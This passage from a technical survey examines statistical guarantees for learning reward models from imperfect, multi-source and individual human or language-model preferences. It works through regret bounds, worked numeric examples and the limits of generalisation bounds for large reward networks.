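### Several imperfect sources of preference

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, do not model how judges deviate but limit the total deviation. In each of N episodes, M sources compare the learner's run with one from a fixed reference policy. A source may be a person, a language model or a rule. For each source, the differences between its preference probabilities and the ideal ones add up to at most ω over all episodes. With known transitions and rewards linear in d features, the regret, measured in the probability of beating the reference run, is of order

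**d√(N/M) + dω,**

up to logarithmic factors. More sources reduce the first term by averaging out noise, but they do not reduce the second.

If four sources each deviate by 0.05 per comparison over 10,000 episodes, √(N/M) is 50 and ω is 500. Doubling the number of sources reduces √(N/M) to about 35 but leaves ω at 500. With four sources, the two terms are equal when the average deviation is 0.005. If a judge's standards permanently differ from the ideal on the runs the learner keeps producing, ω grows in proportion to N, and the average loss per episode need not go to zero.

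No algorithm can avoid regret that grows with ω, the limit on each source's total deviation. Shi and colleagues construct a problem with two actions, one of which beats the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/N and the other with probability 1/2. If every source answers at random, its total deviation is at most ω, but its labels contain no information about which action is better. Any learner therefore has an average regret of at least ω/2 in one of the two versions of the problem. This lower bound matches the upper bound in N, M and ω, but not in the factor d.

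Pooling the labels can be much worse. Shi and colleagues show that an optimistic learner that allows only for random noise can have regret of order ω√N, up to a maximum of N. For ω = 50 and N = 10,000, this expression is 5,000. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons on which plausible reward models disagree strongly, so a few misleading labels cannot move the fit far in a direction with little data. These weights do not measure how reliable each source is. The algorithm also needs an upper limit on ω in advance. If the true value is higher, the only guarantee is the trivial bound N.

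Learning unknown transitions increases the multiplier of ω and adds a term of order √(H²d_P³N), where d_P is the number of features that describe the transitions. Extra sources do not reduce the added term, because they all judge the same runs.

### Individual preferences with shared features

If people want different things, a single reward function may satisfy few of them. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives each person h a separate weight vector w_h but uses the same learned features φ for everyone, so the reward for person h is w_h·φ. For a new person, the features stay fixed and w_h is fitted by ordinary logistic regression.

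The number of judges then matters as well as the number of labels. Let M judges give q labels each, and scale the loss to lie between 0 and 1. For a model chosen in advance, the average loss in the data differs from the population's expected loss by at most

[g + √(g² + 18gM(V_w/q + V_b))]/(3M), with g = log(2/δ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. V_w is the average variance of the loss within one person's labels, and V_b is the variance of the mean loss between people. More labels per judge reduce only the effect of V_w.

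With V_w = 0.05, V_b = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.148 for 6,000 labels from 20 judges. Unlimited labels from the same judges would give the same bound to three decimal places. If 6,000 judges gave one label each, the bound would be 0.009. However, one label per person is not enough to fit that person's own weights, so a design that suits collecting data for the shared features does not suit adapting to an individual.

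Barreto and colleagues tested the method with synthetic users who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length. After ten labels from a new user, a model with 32 learned features predicted about 70% of that user's preferences correctly, averaged over 500 held-out users. Two language models from 2024 that received the same ten labels in their prompts did no better than chance. A version that learned its features without distinguishing between users did no better than a single reward model for everyone. The synthetic labels contained no noise, which makes adaptation easier than it would be with people. With d = 32 features and n = 10 noisy labels, √(d/n) is about 1.8, which is too large for a useful guarantee.

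Barreto and colleagues ran a more realistic test with existing reward models in place of users. They removed examples with little disagreement from the data, and the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases on what remained.

### Human and model judges on the same scale

Language models now often replace human judges, which saves money, but their labels may differ consistently from human ones. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this difference with an ordered-category model. It assumes that the latent score behind a language model's label is β times the human latent score plus γ·x, where x lists properties of the answer such as its length. If γ is zero, the two kinds of judge differ only in how they use the scale.

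They compared six judge models with people on 2,780 answers rated on a five-level scale and on 5,000 pairs labelled as a win, a tie or a loss. The next table gives the range of γ across the six models for a one-standard-deviation increase in each property. A negative value means people valued the property more than the models did.

| Property | Five-level ratings | Win, tie or loss |
|---|---|---|
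| Text length | −0.83 to −0.39 | −2.05 to −0.54 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.31 to −0.12 | |
| Creativity and engagement | | −1.27 to −0.32 |
| Bold text | | 0.25 to 0.77 |

With a coefficient of −0.83, a model that has a 50% chance of rating an answer above a given level has a 30% chance of rating a longer answer that high, even if people would like both equally. For technical questions, Maia Polo and colleagues found no statistically significant differences, although this part of the sample was smaller. They caution that the coefficients are associations, not causal effects. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the coefficients may differ in size for current models.

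Correcting the judge models' probabilities with between 20 and 320 human labels improved accuracy, calibration and log-loss on average, even with γ set to zero. The theory also provides confidence intervals for β and γ, but when a judge model's probabilities come from repeated sampling, it guarantees them only if the number of samples per answer grows faster than the number of answers. The experiments used 50 samples per answer for thousands of answers, so the guarantee does not cover the three judge models whose probabilities came from sampling. Maia Polo and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that its statistical model may be wrong, since human scores and judge models' scores may differ in ways that x does not describe.

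### Features learned from the labels

The last layer of a language-model reward model is linear, so it is tempting to apply the linear theory with d equal to the layer's width. For d = 4,096 and n = 100,000,

√(d/n) = √0.04096 = 0.20.

If the features are fixed and the category probabilities vary little, this is the typical error of the expected score, measured in standard deviations of the label. On a four-level scale with equally likely scores, this error is 0.23 levels.

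This guarantee does not cover the whole network, because training usually adjusts the earlier layers on the same labels, which makes the features depend on the noise in those labels. The data then determine far more than the 4,096 weights. Counting all 7 billion parameters instead would give √(d/n) = 265, which is too large to be useful. Neither parameter count measures how much noise the network can actually fit.

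One could learn the features from half the labels, freeze them and fit the last layer to the other half. The features would then be independent of the labels used in the final fit, and √(d/n) would be 0.29. The true reward may still not be a linear function of the learned features, in which case the fit converges to the closest linear function.

For a frozen feature map, the bound of Ackermann and colleagues covers this case too. Suppose the labels are comparisons, the features have length at most 1, the weights have length at most 5 and all importance weights are 1. The Rademacher complexity is then at most 10/√n, and the loss is at most about 10. At n = 100,000 and 95% confidence, the excess log-loss over the closest linear model is at most 0.21. For comparison, always predicting 0.5 has a log-loss of 0.69. The bound does not contain d, but it limits only the distance to the best last layer,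 not to the truth.

### Bounds for general function classes

Bounds for arbitrary reward functions replace d with a measure of the function class's complexity. Shi and colleagues extend their result this way, using the eluder dimension and the *covering number*, which is the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class to a given accuracy. Their extended bound still contains the term in ω. The eluder dimension and covering number are hard to calculate for a large reward network.

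Barreto and colleagues give an explicit upper bound on their covering number, but it allows for every possible function of the user, the prompt and the two answers. With only 100 users, 1,000 prompts and ten answers, the logarithm of this upper bound at accuracy 0.1 is 23 million. More than 30 million judges would then be needed for their bound on the fitted model's loss to fall below 1, the largest possible loss.

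Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, criticise earlier bounds as impossible to compute, because some depend on the complexity of an unknown function class and others on the unknown true parameters. Zhu and colleagues' extension to nonlinear rewards also has a term that does not shrink as n grows. Chen and colleagues instead bound the parameter error using the gradient of the reward difference with respect to the d parameters. Their matrix Σ averages the outer products of these gradients over the compared pairs, like a design matrix with gradients in place of features. For linear rewards, the bound is again of order κ√(d/n). For nonlinear rewards, it goes to zero as n grows if the smallest eigenvalue of Σ stays above a positive constant and some further conditions hold.

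Their first theorem does not meet their own standard, because it evaluates Σ at the true parameters. A second theorem uses the learned parameters, which makes Σ computable in principle. With either set of parameters, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is zero whenever the network has more parameters than there are comparisons, just as the smallest eigenvalue of S_n is zero when n is less than d. The first theorem requires this eigenvalue to be positive, so it cannot apply to a network with 7 billion parameters trained on 100,000 comparisons.

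The first theorem also limits how nonlinear the reward can be. Let b_1 and b_2 bound the reward's first and second derivatives with respect to the parameters, and let B bound the length of the parameter vector. The theorem's condition on B implies that

**b_2 B < b_1/(4d).**

The smallest eigenvalue of Σ is at most 4b_1²/d, which corresponds to the limit of 1/d for S_n. The product b_2B limits how much the gradient can change between the centre and the edge of the allowed region. Even when the eigenvalue is at this limit, the condition for d = 4,096 requires the change to be less than 0.006% of the largest gradient that the assumptions allow, so the theorem covers only rewards that are practically linear in their parameters.
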